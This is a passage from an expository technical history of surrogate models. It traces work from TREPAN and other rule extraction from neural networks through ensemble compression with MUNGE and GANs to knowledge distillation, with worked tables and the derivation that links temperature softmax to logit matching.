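The trade-off between fidelity and tree size was clearest on NETtalk, where fidelity kept rising as Craven allowed more nodes. A user has to decide whether the added fidelity justifies having more tests to read.

On the promoter and telephone problems, larger trees were not appreciably more faithful to the networks. For promoters, Craven attributed this to the limits of decision trees as a way of describing the networks. The networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, and a tree needs a great many tests to express such a weighted sum. M-of-n tests come closer to a weighted sum, and a promoter tree with a single m-of-n test was more faithful than much larger trees with only single-feature tests.

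Counting nodes flatters m-of-n trees, so Craven also counted every condition in every test. The networks in the paper and the thesis have the same accuracy on the four problems that the two works share, which makes it possible to see what the later version of TREPAN gained and how much its trees grew:

| Problem | Fidelity, paper | Fidelity, thesis | Conditions, paper | Conditions, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
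| coding | 92.4 | 94.1 | 36.0 | 70.5 |
| heart | 94.1 | 96.0 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| promoter | 85.7 | 89.1 | 23.8 | 105.5 |
| voting | 95.9 | 96.8 | 20.8 | 29.7 |

Fidelity and the number of conditions both rose on all four problems. On the promoter problem, fidelity rose by 3.4 points and the trees more than quadrupled in size. Craven changed several parts of the algorithm at once, so the extra conditions may not have caused all of the gain in fidelity.

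Craven argued that TREPAN's trees were generally as comprehensible as those learned directly from the data. By his count of conditions, they were smaller than C4.5's on three problems and larger on the other three. On the promoter problem, TREPAN's trees averaged 105.5 conditions, while C4.5's averaged 7. More importantly, size was only a proxy for comprehensibility. Craven cited psychological research showing that people prefer simple concepts, but he never asked doctors or biologists to read the trees and predict what the network would do.

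The order in which TREPAN expands its leaves had little effect on fidelity. Craven compared TREPAN with a version that adds a whole level of the tree at a time, and the two had similar fidelity on every problem.

### An average hides where the disagreements lie

Craven used the two borrowed networks to look more closely at the cases behind the average. One came from Crites and Barto, who had trained it to control lifts in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. For each decision, the network estimates the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and takes the action with the higher value. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and recorded 16,623 situations with the action chosen in each. From these, TREPAN learned a tree with only four internal nodes.

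On new downward traffic the tree's fidelity was 89.4 per cent. It was 90.8 per cent when some passengers were also going up, and 91.9 per cent with twice as many upward passengers, although TREPAN had learned only from downward traffic. Craven then plotted the network's value estimates for the two actions in a sample of test situations. The disagreements lay close to the line where the two estimates were equal. When one action was clearly better, the tree nearly always chose the same one as the network. In most of the disagreements, the tree's choice was only slightly worse than the network's, judged by the network's own estimates.

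These figures come from situations that arose while the network controlled the lifts. If the tree controlled them, the cars would stop at different floors and end up in situations the test doesn't cover.

Weigend and colleagues had trained the other network to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. It predicted the size of the next day's change, but Craven had TREPAN describe only the direction, up or down. The tree reached a fidelity near 80 per cent with its first test and hardly improved after that, which Craven found disappointing. Over the 216 test days, however, it predicted the direction correctly 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for the network, a difference of two days. They disagreed on roughly 43 days, so the network must have been right on only about half of those, 22 or 23, and the tree on the rest.

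The tree and the network predicted different directions on one day in five. Craven's explanation was that many of the network's forecasts were close to zero, where a tiny difference is enough to turn "up" into "down". He also simulated trading on the predictions, with a small charge for each change of position, and the tree's profits tracked the network's closely. The profits support his explanation only indirectly, since they depend on how far the rate really moved and cover one short stretch of trading. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article about the same network, reports that the extracted tree predicts as accurately as the network. That may be a fair description of the forecasts, but it leaves out how often the two disagreed.

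For somebody checking a classifier for errors, the disagreements can fall in a much worse place. The formulas used above for the heart patients also give fidelity separately for the cases that the network got right and those it got wrong. Applied to the thesis results for the four problems with two classes, they give these approximate percentages:

| Problem | Fidelity overall | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
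|---|---|---|---|
| coding | 94 | 96 | 58 |
| heart | 96 | 97 | 91 |
| promoter | 89 | 92 | 59 |
| voting | 97 | 98 | 85 |

The coding networks made mistakes on about 1,180 of the 20,000 DNA sequences. The trees reproduced about 690 of those mistakes and gave the right answer on the other 490. If a biologist used the trees to find out where the networks go wrong, they would miss about four in ten of the errors, despite an overall fidelity of 94 per cent. (The numbers for promoter and voting rest on only a few dozen mistakes each, so they are much less certain.)

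The same thing may be happening here as with the lifts. Networks often make their mistakes on borderline cases, where a slightly different model is also most likely to give another answer. The disagreement does little harm when the two answers are about equally good, but in an audit the borderline cases may matter most. Craven didn't report fidelity on the networks' mistakes, although it can be obtained from his figures. *NN2Rules* reports it as a separate measure, on the grounds that people often use explanations to debug a model.

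### Limits that Craven admitted

Craven listed three main limitations of TREPAN. It could not describe real-valued predictions, it sometimes failed to find a tree that was both short and faithful, and it had no strong theoretical guarantee about how much computation a given level of fidelity would take.

He had worked around the first of these by reducing the lift and exchange-rate networks to two classes each. He suggested adding a third class, "either", for lift decisions where the two actions are about equally good, and extending TREPAN to *regression trees*, which give a number at each leaf. For networks that trees describe badly, he suggested other readable forms, such as ordered lists of rules. He also thought that looking inside the network might reveal useful combinations of features to test, though this would lose some of the simplicity of treating the network as an oracle.

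A later algorithm, TREPAC, adds the guarantee that TREPAN lacked. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes how TREPAC learns a tree from membership queries within the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework, which is used to calculate how many examples a learner needs for a given error and confidence level. If TREPAC trains on enough examples and its tree misclassifies few enough of them, then with probability greater than 1 − δ the tree disagrees with the target on less than a share ε of inputs. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, for example, one can be 95 per cent confident that fidelity is above 90 per cent.

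A PAC guarantee covers fidelity only on the distribution that generated the queries, so it would not have helped the telephone trees, which needed more realistic queries.

In *Rule Extraction*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) conceded that nearly a decade of active research on rule extraction had made less impact than it should have. They still thought that the need for readable descriptions of complex models was greater than ever, and that rule extraction could meet it if researchers worked on several commonly overlooked issues.

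## From readable rules to model compression, 1996–2006

The target model in Craven's telephone study was already an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions he combined into one. Ensembles became popular in the 1990s because they often predicted better than any of their members, but they were also a new kind of opaque model. A person can follow one decision tree from root to leaf, but a vote among fifty trees has no single path to follow, even if every tree is short.

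Researchers therefore began building surrogates of ensembles, at first as readable trees and rules. By 2006 some no longer cared whether people could read the surrogate, as long as it was small and fast. Neural networks, which had been the complicated target in rule extraction, became the simple surrogate in model compression.

### One tree in place of many

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) described a simple way to build an ensemble. Bagging draws 1,000 cases at random with replacement from a training set of 1,000, so some cases appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. It trains a model on this sample, repeats the process many times, and combines the models' predictions by vote, or by averaging if the answer is a number. This works well with decision trees because a small change in the data can change a tree a lot. The trees then make different mistakes, and the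 vote cancels many of them.

A single tree can in principle reproduce any vote among trees exactly, but it may have to be very large. Suppose nine trees each test a different yes/no feature, and the majority decides. The ensemble contains nine tests, but a single tree that always agrees with it needs 251.

In *Born Again Trees*, also from 1996, Breiman and Shang tried to find a single tree that would predict like an ensemble of trees. They generated new inputs, labeled them with the ensemble, and grew a tree on the results. TREPAN uses much the same method to approximate a neural network.

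Domingos proposed a similar method for rules, called CMM (Combined Multiple Models), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples via Multiple Models* (1997). He thought a learning program's output should be accurate, stable and comprehensible to count as knowledge. Ensembles improve accuracy and stability but sacrifice comprehensibility, which CMM tries to recover by running the learning program again. The version that Domingos (1998) evaluated used C4.5RULES, which produces if-then rules, as the learning program and bagging to build the ensemble. It generated many artificial examples, labelled them with the ensemble, added the original examples, and ran C4.5RULES on the whole set.

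The ensemble guided the choice of artificial examples as well as their labels. Rules are convenient for this because one can create an example that a rule covers by giving the features in the rule values that satisfy it and filling in the other features.

On 26 benchmark data sets, CMM kept an average of 60 per cent of bagging's accuracy gain over a single run of C4.5RULES. Its rule sets were more stable than the single run's, but typically two to six times as complex. If one run gave 20 rules with an accuracy of 80 per cent and bagging raised the accuracy to 85 per cent, a typical CMM result would be 40 to 120 rules with an accuracy of 83 per cent. A user could trade accuracy against size by changing the number of artificial examples.

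A set of 120 rules is probably no longer readable, and the accuracy figures are weak evidence of fidelity. In the example just given, with two classes, the rules and the ensemble could agree on anywhere from 68 to 98 per cent of cases.

In *From Ensemble Methods To Comprehensible Models*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana selected the ensemble member that behaved most like the combined solution, instead of training a new model. The result is as readable as any single member. However, there may be no member that closely matches the combined solution, whereas CMM can build rules that no member contains.

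### Matching the model or being right

CMM used the ensemble only as a means of getting readable rules that predicted well. Someone auditing the ensemble would instead want rules that copied its mistakes. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, argued that researchers had confused these two purposes.

He had run into the problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues had published for extracting rules from ensembles of neural networks. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the reverse. Researchers tried to satisfy all four criteria that Andrews and colleagues had listed for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training runs classify cases the same way). These criteria gave no way to choose between the two configurations.

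Zhou showed with a single case why extracted rules cannot always maximise both accuracy and fidelity to the network. If the network misclassifies an input, the rules can give the right class only by disagreeing with the network, which lowers their fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Several researchers had reported extracted rules that generalised better than the network they came from, and making those rules fully faithful would have made them less accurate.

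Zhou's solution was to separate two tasks. *Rule extraction using neural networks* uses the network as a tool to produce an accurate, readable classifier, which should not be judged on its fidelity to the network. *Rule extraction for neural networks* aims to explain how a particular network behaves. Accuracy is irrelevant to this second task, and rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they don't match its behaviour. Zhou considered the first task the field's main goal, arguing that people use networks for their accuracy and would switch to a more accurate method if there were one.

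Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree disagreed with the network on about 18 patients and classified 5 of them correctly. Those 5 cases are improvements if the tree is used for diagnosis, though all 18 are errors if it is used to describe the network. Craven wanted trees that were faithful to the network, but he also recommended them for being more accurate than the trees C4.5 produced.

Researchers continued to report both fidelity and accuracy after 2004, and there is a good case for doing so. Zhou's dilemma, the conflict between the two aims, arises only on inputs that the target gets wrong. Where the target is right and the surrogate is wrong, correcting the surrogate improves both measures. By the formulas in the previous section, this was the most common failing of Craven's promoter trees, affecting about 7 per cent of all cases. Correcting those errors would have raised fidelity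 from 89 to about 96 per cent and accuracy from 87 to about 94.

The conflict matters more when the target is less accurate. A perfectly accurate surrogate has a fidelity equal to the target's accuracy, which would be about 94 per cent for the coding networks but only 65 per cent for the telephone ensemble. Even then, researchers can report fidelity separately for the cases the target gets right and the cases it gets wrong, so that readers with either aim have the number they need.

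Zhou's claim that fidelity is useless for the first task also seems too strong. A hospital that has tested a network for years and wants to replace it with readable rules needs to know how often the rules will disagree with the network, even if both are equally accurate on average. But his main point holds, because a single score combining accuracy and fidelity would hide which aim a surrogate serves.

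### A small network that replaces a large ensemble

*Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) addressed the size and slowness of the best classifiers, which were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models. These ensembles took up too much storage for a handheld computer, needed too much computation for a hearing aid, and ran too slowly for a company such as Google, which had enormous numbers of cases to classify. None of these uses requires a model that people can read.

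The teachers were unusually complicated. Caruana explained in *Candidate Talk* that they came from *ensemble selection*, an earlier method from his group that usually outperformed bagging, boosting, random forests and other ways of combining models. It trains a large library of models and then picks a combination that does well on held-out data. In another talk, *Model Compression*, Caruana (2007) described an ensemble with members from ten different learning methods. Decompositional extraction would not work on such an ensemble, because its members have no common internal structure to take apart.

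The procedure starts with a large set of unlabelled inputs, either collected or generated. The ensemble makes a prediction for each input, and a single neural network is then trained on these inputs and predictions as if they were ordinary training data.

If the small network learns only from the original data, which may be a few thousand labelled cases, it can be flexible enough to fit the noise in them and predict badly on new ones. Papamakarios (2015) points out in *Distilling Model Knowledge* that this risk almost disappears when the ensemble can label as many inputs as the network needs. The method therefore relies on the ensemble having learned a fairly simple function, which a small network can represent but could not easily learn from the original data alone.

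According to Caruana, the compressed models were nearly as accurate as the ensembles and more than 1,000 times smaller and faster. CMM kept 60 per cent of its ensemble's gain in accuracy. The two results come from different data and different ensembles, so comparing them doesn't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. Still, a network with hundreds of weights can represent many functions that would take a very long list of rules, and compression could use such networks because its models didn't have to be readable.

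Caruana, quoted on the blog FastML, describes a large model that does the learning and a small one that then makes the predictions in practice. In Zhou's terms, this is a way of using the ensemble rather than explaining it. But synthetic inputs have no true labels, so the small model can learn from them only by matching the large one, even though its final test is usually accuracy.

### RANDOM, NBE and MUNGE

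The first step of the procedure, obtaining unlabelled inputs, is often the hardest. Unlabelled images and web pages are plentiful, but suitable unlabelled medical records may not be. Buciluǎ and colleagues considered three methods of generating inputs from the training set: RANDOM, NBE and MUNGE.

RANDOM draws each feature's value independently from its distribution in the training set. This is in effect TREPAN's simplest query distribution, which it uses at the root of a tree, though TREPAN also mixes in the real training cases. Both methods ignore dependencies between features, so they generate contradictory synthetic cases, such as patients whose lab tests conflict.

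The problem grows quickly with the number of dependencies. Suppose a data set has ten independent pairs of tests, and the two tests in each pair always agree and are positive half the time. RANDOM makes the tests in any one pair agree only half the time, so only one in 1,024 of its synthetic patients could exist.

Naive Bayes estimation (NBE) divides the data into groups and draws each feature separately within a group. With a single pair of tests, two groups are enough to avoid contradictions, one for patients who are positive on both tests and one for patients who are negative on both. With ten independent pairs, NBE would need a group for each of the 1,024 possible combinations to avoid contradictions completely.

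MUNGE doesn't model the distribution at all. It makes new cases by mixing each real case with its nearest neighbour. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* gives a version in code for continuous features, which works as follows:

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and copy the training set.
2. Take a case *e* from the copy and find the case *e′* that is closest to it.
3. Go through the features one at a time. With probability *p*, change the feature in both cases. Otherwise leave it alone.
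4. To change a feature with values *a* in *e* and *a′* in *e′*, draw a new value for *e* from a normal distribution centred on *a′*, and a new value for *e′* from one centred on *a*. Both distributions have a standard deviation of |*a* − *a′*|/*s*, where *s* is a number that the user sets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every case in the copy, then add the altered copy to the synthetic data.
6. Start again from a fresh copy until there are enough cases.

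For a feature with separate categories, the two cases simply exchange values in step 4.

Suppose a training set has only two cases, A and B, so each is the other's nearest neighbour, and that *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 2. The first feature is 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. On A's turn, the first feature is randomly selected for a change, but the second is not. The standard deviation is the difference between the two values divided by *s*, or 0.10/2 = 0.05. A's new value comes from a normal distribution centred on 0.30, and B's from one centred on 0.20. Say these new values are 0.33 and 0.18. On B's turn, neither feature is selected.

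| | A, first feature | A, second feature | B, first feature | B, second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| After A's turn | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| After B's turn | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The last row contains the two synthetic cases. The low value of the first feature now occurs with the high value of the second, a combination that wasn't in the data. If the two original cases had shared a value for a feature, the standard deviation would have been zero and the value would not have changed.

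MUNGE therefore preserves many dependencies without having to identify them. A patient who is positive on both lab tests will usually have a nearest neighbour who is also positive on both, and exchanging identical values changes nothing. When neighbours differ on both tests, MUNGE can produce a contradiction by exchanging only one. The chance of this in a single turn is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 per cent for *p* = 0.5 and 18 per cent for *p* = 0.1. A lower *p* therefore gives more realistic cases, but they are closer to copies of real ones and teach the student less. According to the blog post, the synthetic data were very sensitive to both *p* and *s*.

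Papamakarios reports that the naive Bayes generator (NBE) underperformed, and he attributes this to its weakness as a model of the data. This fits Craven's telephone result, in which synthetic cases with independently drawn features lowered fidelity. But comparing NBE with MUNGE doesn't isolate the effect of dependencies between features, because NBE captures some of them and MUNGE differs in other ways too, such as keeping every synthetic case close to a real one. A cleaner test would break the dependencies in a data set a few at a time without changing anything else.

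### Better generators

Papamakarios tried something close to Craven's untested idea of drawing queries from a Bayesian network. He used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and generated queries with NADE, a neural network that produces an image one pixel at a time. The probability for each pixel depends on all the pixels already produced.

The teacher was an ensemble of neural networks that recognised 98.7 per cent of the test digits. The student was a single network with a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. Papamakarios trained it on the ensemble's outputs for real training images, images generated by NADE, or random noise. He also trained a network of the same size on the true labels. He then repeated the experiment with only a tenth of the real images available for training the students and NADE. The table gives each small network's percentage accuracy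 on the test digits.

| Inputs and labels | All the real images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels | 97.1 | 94.4 |
| Real images, ensemble's outputs | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| NADE images, ensemble's outputs | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Random noise, ensemble's outputs | 92.0 | 85.0 |

The generator made little difference when there were plenty of real images. When there were few, the ensemble's outputs on those images added almost nothing to accuracy, while its outputs on new NADE images added about two points. So the student benefited from the teacher mainly because the teacher could provide outputs for more inputs. Craven's heart, promoter and coding results had a similar pattern.

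The noise result is surprising in the other direction. A network trained only on images of static could still recognise about nine in ten real digits, so off-distribution queries carried a good deal of information about the target. They were just much less efficient than realistic ones. (The noise was also cruder than RANDOM, which would at least have kept the corners of the image black.)

Papamakarios also tried to get more information from each query by training the student to match both the teacher's output and how that output would change if each of the 784 pixels changed slightly. With a tenth of the real images, this raised accuracy from 94.6 to 96.4 per cent, almost as much as using NADE. It did badly with noise, and accuracy fell to 64 per cent in the larger experiment. The method also requires the teacher's derivatives, which a model that returns only a class can't supply.

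He measured success by the student's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the true digit, not by its fidelity to the ensemble. Given its accuracy, the best student could have disagreed with the ensemble on anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7 per cent of test images.

In *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) compared MUNGE with a newer kind of generator, the *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. One produces synthetic cases and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic cases. Liu and colleagues noted that many researchers reused the teacher's training data for the student, and they wanted to know how much this hurt the student's performance.

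Their teacher was a random forest of 500 decision trees, and their student was a single tree. They tested the method on three problems: detecting signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, detecting gamma rays with a telescope (MAGIC), and predicting whether a web page would stay interesting over time (Evergreen). The Higgs figures are accuracies in per cent, and the others are AUC scores, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

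| Problem | Training cases | Forest | Tree, true labels | Tree, forest's outputs on training data | Tree, MUNGE data | Tree, GAN data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 1,000 | 66.4 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Higgs | 100,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| MAGIC | 10,000 | 0.935 | 0.785 | 0.895 | 0.909 | 0.918 |
| Evergreen | 5,000 | 0.889 | 0.731 | 0.856 | 0.878 | 0.882 |

Domingos's measure, the share of the ensemble's gain that the surrogate keeps, makes the rows easier to compare. On the larger Higgs problem, the tree kept 6 per cent of the gain with training data, 27 per cent with MUNGE and 71 per cent with the GAN. (The paper's text lists the GAN tree's accuracy as 68.5 instead of 69.6, which would lower its share to 61 per cent.) On Evergreen the shares were 79, 93 and 96 per cent.

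Synthetic inputs helped in every row, and the GAN always beat MUNGE, even though Liu and colleagues reported MUNGE's best result over all the settings they tried. The difference was only 0.004 on Evergreen, too small to mean much, but nearly five points on the larger Higgs problem. This is possibly because several of the Higgs features are calculated from the others, so changing features separately breaks exact relationships between them, though the experiment didn't test this.

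Liu and colleagues argue that a GAN can help, even though it learns from the same training data and adds no information about the world, because the student's task is to imitate the teacher. The teacher can label any input exactly, so the only limit is the number of queries one can run. Synthetic examples are less useful in ordinary learning because their true labels are unknown.

The student was a decision tree, as in TREPAN, but Liu and colleagues chose it for speed. On Evergreen, it needed 336 times less computation and storage than the forest. They set no limit on the tree's depth and trained it on nine synthetic cases for every real one, so it was probably far too large to read.

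They also compressed neural networks that classify small colour photographs. For one pair of teacher and student networks, the student's accuracy was 66.2 per cent when it learned from the true labels alone, 71.5 when it also learned from the teacher's outputs for the training images, and 76.7 when they mixed in GAN images. The best mixture for this pair was 80 per cent GAN images, but for the other pairs it was 20 per cent. Real images worked best early in training, presumably because they were more like the test images. GAN images became useful later, when the student had begun to overfit the real ones.

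Organisations can also exchange synthetic data in place of personal records they are not allowed to share. *TUTOR* (2020) describes a system that generates 100,000 artificial cases, labels them with a trained neural network, and trains a second network only on these cases. On real test data, the second network did about as well as a network trained on the real records, and in six of nine comparisons its accuracy was 0.2 to 7.2 per cent higher.

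## Knowledge distillation, 2014–2015

By 2014 the most accurate networks for speech and images had several hidden layers, while the networks Craven studied had at most one. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used model compression to test whether the extra layers were necessary. They trained deep networks, then *shallow* students with a single layer of nonlinear hidden units to reproduce the deep networks' outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and named it *distillation*.

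### Shallow students of deep teachers

A network that chooses among several classes first computes a score for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by their sum. Logits of 10, 20 and 30 become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. A student trained on these probabilities can get away with ignoring the first two classes. Ba and Caruana therefore trained their students on the logits, by minimising the squared error

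$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert g(x_k) - v_k \rVert^2$$

where *vₖ* is the teacher's list of logits for input *xₖ* and *g*(*xₖ*) is the student's. They also tried two ways of matching the probabilities, and both worked less well.

Their first test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, and the task was to recognise individual speech sounds. The training set has 1.1 million short audio frames. They had no unlabelled speech of the same kind, so they reused the training frames with the labels removed. The teacher was an ensemble of nine *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input. The table gives the percentage of speech sounds that each network got wrong on the test speakers.

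| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | true labels | 12 million | 23.1 |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | true labels | 180 million | 23.6 |
| Three hidden layers | true labels | 12 million | 21.9 |
| Convolutional, plus three hidden layers | true labels | 13 million | 19.5 |
| Ensemble of nine convolutional networks | true labels | 125 million | 18.5 |
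| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | ensemble's logits | 12 million | 21.6 |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | ensemble's logits | 180 million | 20.0 |

Using fifty times as many hidden units did not improve the network when it was trained on the true labels, but clearly improved it when trained on the ensemble's logits. The larger network trained on the logits came within half a point of a single convolutional network.

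Such wide networks took weeks to train until Ba and Caruana put a layer of 250 linear units between the inputs and the 400,000 hidden units, which cut the number of weights between them from 738 million to about 100 million. The added layer doesn't make the network deeper in any useful sense, because two linear steps in a row can be multiplied into one.

The second test was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ba and Caruana could add a million unlabelled images to its 50,000 training images. Networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave the student one convolutional layer. Its error rate was 14.2 per cent, compared with 11.0 for its teacher, an ensemble of four networks, and 21.8 for the same architecture trained on the true labels.

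Ba and Caruana suggested several reasons why a teacher model's outputs are better training material than the original labels. The teacher may have corrected some mistakes in the labels. Its outputs depend only on inputs the student also receives, whereas the original labels may depend on information missing from the data. On difficult cases, the teacher spreads its probability over several classes, while the original label assigns all of it to one. All of this makes overfitting less likely, and their shallow students did tend not to overfit.

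### Does a good student make the teacher's depth unnecessary?

Ba and Caruana argued that if a shallow network can mimic a deep one "with high fidelity" using the same number of parameters, then the function the deep network learned doesn't have to be deep. The argument is sound, but they support its premise about fidelity with evidence about accuracy.

On TIMIT, the shallow student with 12 million parameters did about as well as the network with three hidden layers and the same number of parameters. The student had learned from the convolutional ensemble, not from that network, and its error rate was 3.1 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. The result therefore shows that some shallow network of this size is about as accurate as a typical deep one. Showing that a shallow network can compute the same function as a particular deep network would require comparing their outputs on each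 input.

A shallow network could evidently represent a better function than it could learn from the labels, so the training method limited it more than its size did. The student networks also kept improving as Ba and Caruana used better teachers, which suggested that the students had not reached their limit.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 was weaker, as Caruana and a larger group later acknowledged. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, pointed out that the shallow student there had been 30 times larger than the deep teacher and still several points less accurate. The teacher was itself several points behind the best models. (The 2014 paper lists about 35,000 parameters for the teacher, which would make the student 2,000 times larger. Urban and colleagues list 2.1 million.)

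Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment with limits on the size of the students. The teacher was an ensemble of 16 deep networks that classified 93.8 per cent of the test images correctly. A student's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the student may only have been badly trained. To reduce this risk, they ran an automated search for the best layer widths and training settings for each kind of student. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

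| Convolutional layers | 10 million parameters, true labels | 10 million parameters, teacher's logits | 31.6 million parameters, teacher's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best of five depths) | – | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Learning from the teacher helped at every depth, and it helped the shallowest convolutional network most, but it could not make up for missing layers. Students needed three or four convolutional layers to come close to the teacher, which had eight, so the successful students were not shallow. The paper's abstract opens by answering the question in its title with "Yes, they do." A student's success on one task therefore doesn't establish that depth is generally unnecessary.

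### Softening the targets

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean started from the same observation as Ba and Caruana, that the small probabilities in a teacher's output are informative. For a picture of a BMW, the teacher gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one far larger than it gives "carrot". One handwritten 2 may have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they have almost no influence in ordinary training because they are so close to zero.

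Matching logits is one way around this. Hinton and colleagues instead changed the softmax by adding a *temperature*, *T*:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *zᵢ* is the logit for class *i* and *qᵢ* is its probability. An ordinary softmax has *T* = 1. Raising *T* shrinks the differences between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the probabilities become more even. For logits of 6, 3 and 0:

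| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| *T* = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes. At *T* = 1, the second class is 20 times as likely as the third, but together they have only 5 per cent of the probability. At *T* = 3 they have a third of it, enough for errors on them to add substantially to the student's loss. At very high temperatures, all three probabilities approach one third.

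Hinton and colleagues distilled a teacher by running it at a high temperature on a *transfer set* of inputs and using the resulting probabilities as *soft targets* for the student. They trained the student at the same temperature, then set its temperature back to 1 for use. The transfer set could be unlabelled, but they found that the teacher's own training set worked well.

When the true labels were available, a second term in the training objective rewarded the student for predicting them at *T* = 1. This term usually worked best with a much smaller weight than the soft-target term. The gradients from the soft targets shrink in proportion to 1/*T*², so the soft-target term has to be multiplied by *T*² to keep the balance between the two terms the same when the temperature changes.

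### How soft targets turn into logit matching

The two methods are closely related, and the gradient shows how. Let *vᵢ* be the teacher's logits and *pᵢ* its soft targets, and let *zᵢ* and *qᵢ* be the student's logits and probabilities at the same temperature. The student minimises the cross-entropy

$$C = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j, \qquad \log q_j = \frac{z_j}{T} - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k/T)$$

Raising *zᵢ* slightly changes log *qⱼ* at a rate of (1 − *qᵢ*)/*T* if *j* is *i*, and −*qᵢ*/*T* otherwise. Since the targets *pⱼ* add up to 1, the terms combine into

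$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i - p_i)$$

Training therefore raises a logit when the student's probability is too low and lowers it when the probability is too high.

If *T* is large compared with the logits, then exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) is close to 1 + *zᵢ*/*T*. Suppose also that both sets of logits are *centred*, meaning that each adds up to zero. With *N* classes, the exponentials in the softmax's denominator then add up to about *N*, which gives

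$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{z_i}{NT}, \qquad p_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{v_i}{NT}$$

The 1/*N* terms cancel in *qᵢ* − *pᵢ*, and

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{NT^2}\,(z_i - v_i)$$

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of ½(*zᵢ* − *vᵢ*)², the squared error between the logits. Ba and Caruana's method is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation, provided the logits are centred.

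An example shows the effect. The teacher's logits are 6, 3 and 0, which become 3, 0 and −3 when centred, and the untrained student's logits are all 0. The table gives the gradient for each student logit, multiplied by *T*² to make the rows comparable. Training raises logits with negative gradients and lowers those with positive gradients.

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
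| *T* = 1 | −0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| *T* = 3 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| *T* = 20 | −1.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Logit matching | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At *T* = 1, training lowers the logits of classes 2 and 3 almost equally, as if both classes were simply wrong. At *T* = 20, it barely changes the logit of class 2, which is already right, and mainly changes that of class 3.

A student that could match the soft targets exactly would have the same differences between logits at any temperature. Real students can't, so the choice of temperature determines which errors they make. At low temperatures, very negative logits have little effect on the student's training. This may help, because the teacher's own training hardly constrains those logits and they could be mostly noise, but it may also discard useful information. Hinton and colleagues left the question to experiment. On handwritten digits, all temperatures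 above 8 gave similar results for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for students with only 30 units per layer.

The centring condition matters because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so logits of 10, 20 and 30 produce the same soft targets as −10, 0 and 10 at any temperature. Ba and Caruana used this pair to argue for training on logits, because the teacher has treated the two cases differently and this difference is lost in the probabilities. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that at high temperatures the sum of a student's logits drifts far from zero. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) proves that the two methods coincide only if the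 temperature is infinite and the student's logits start with the same mean as the teacher's.

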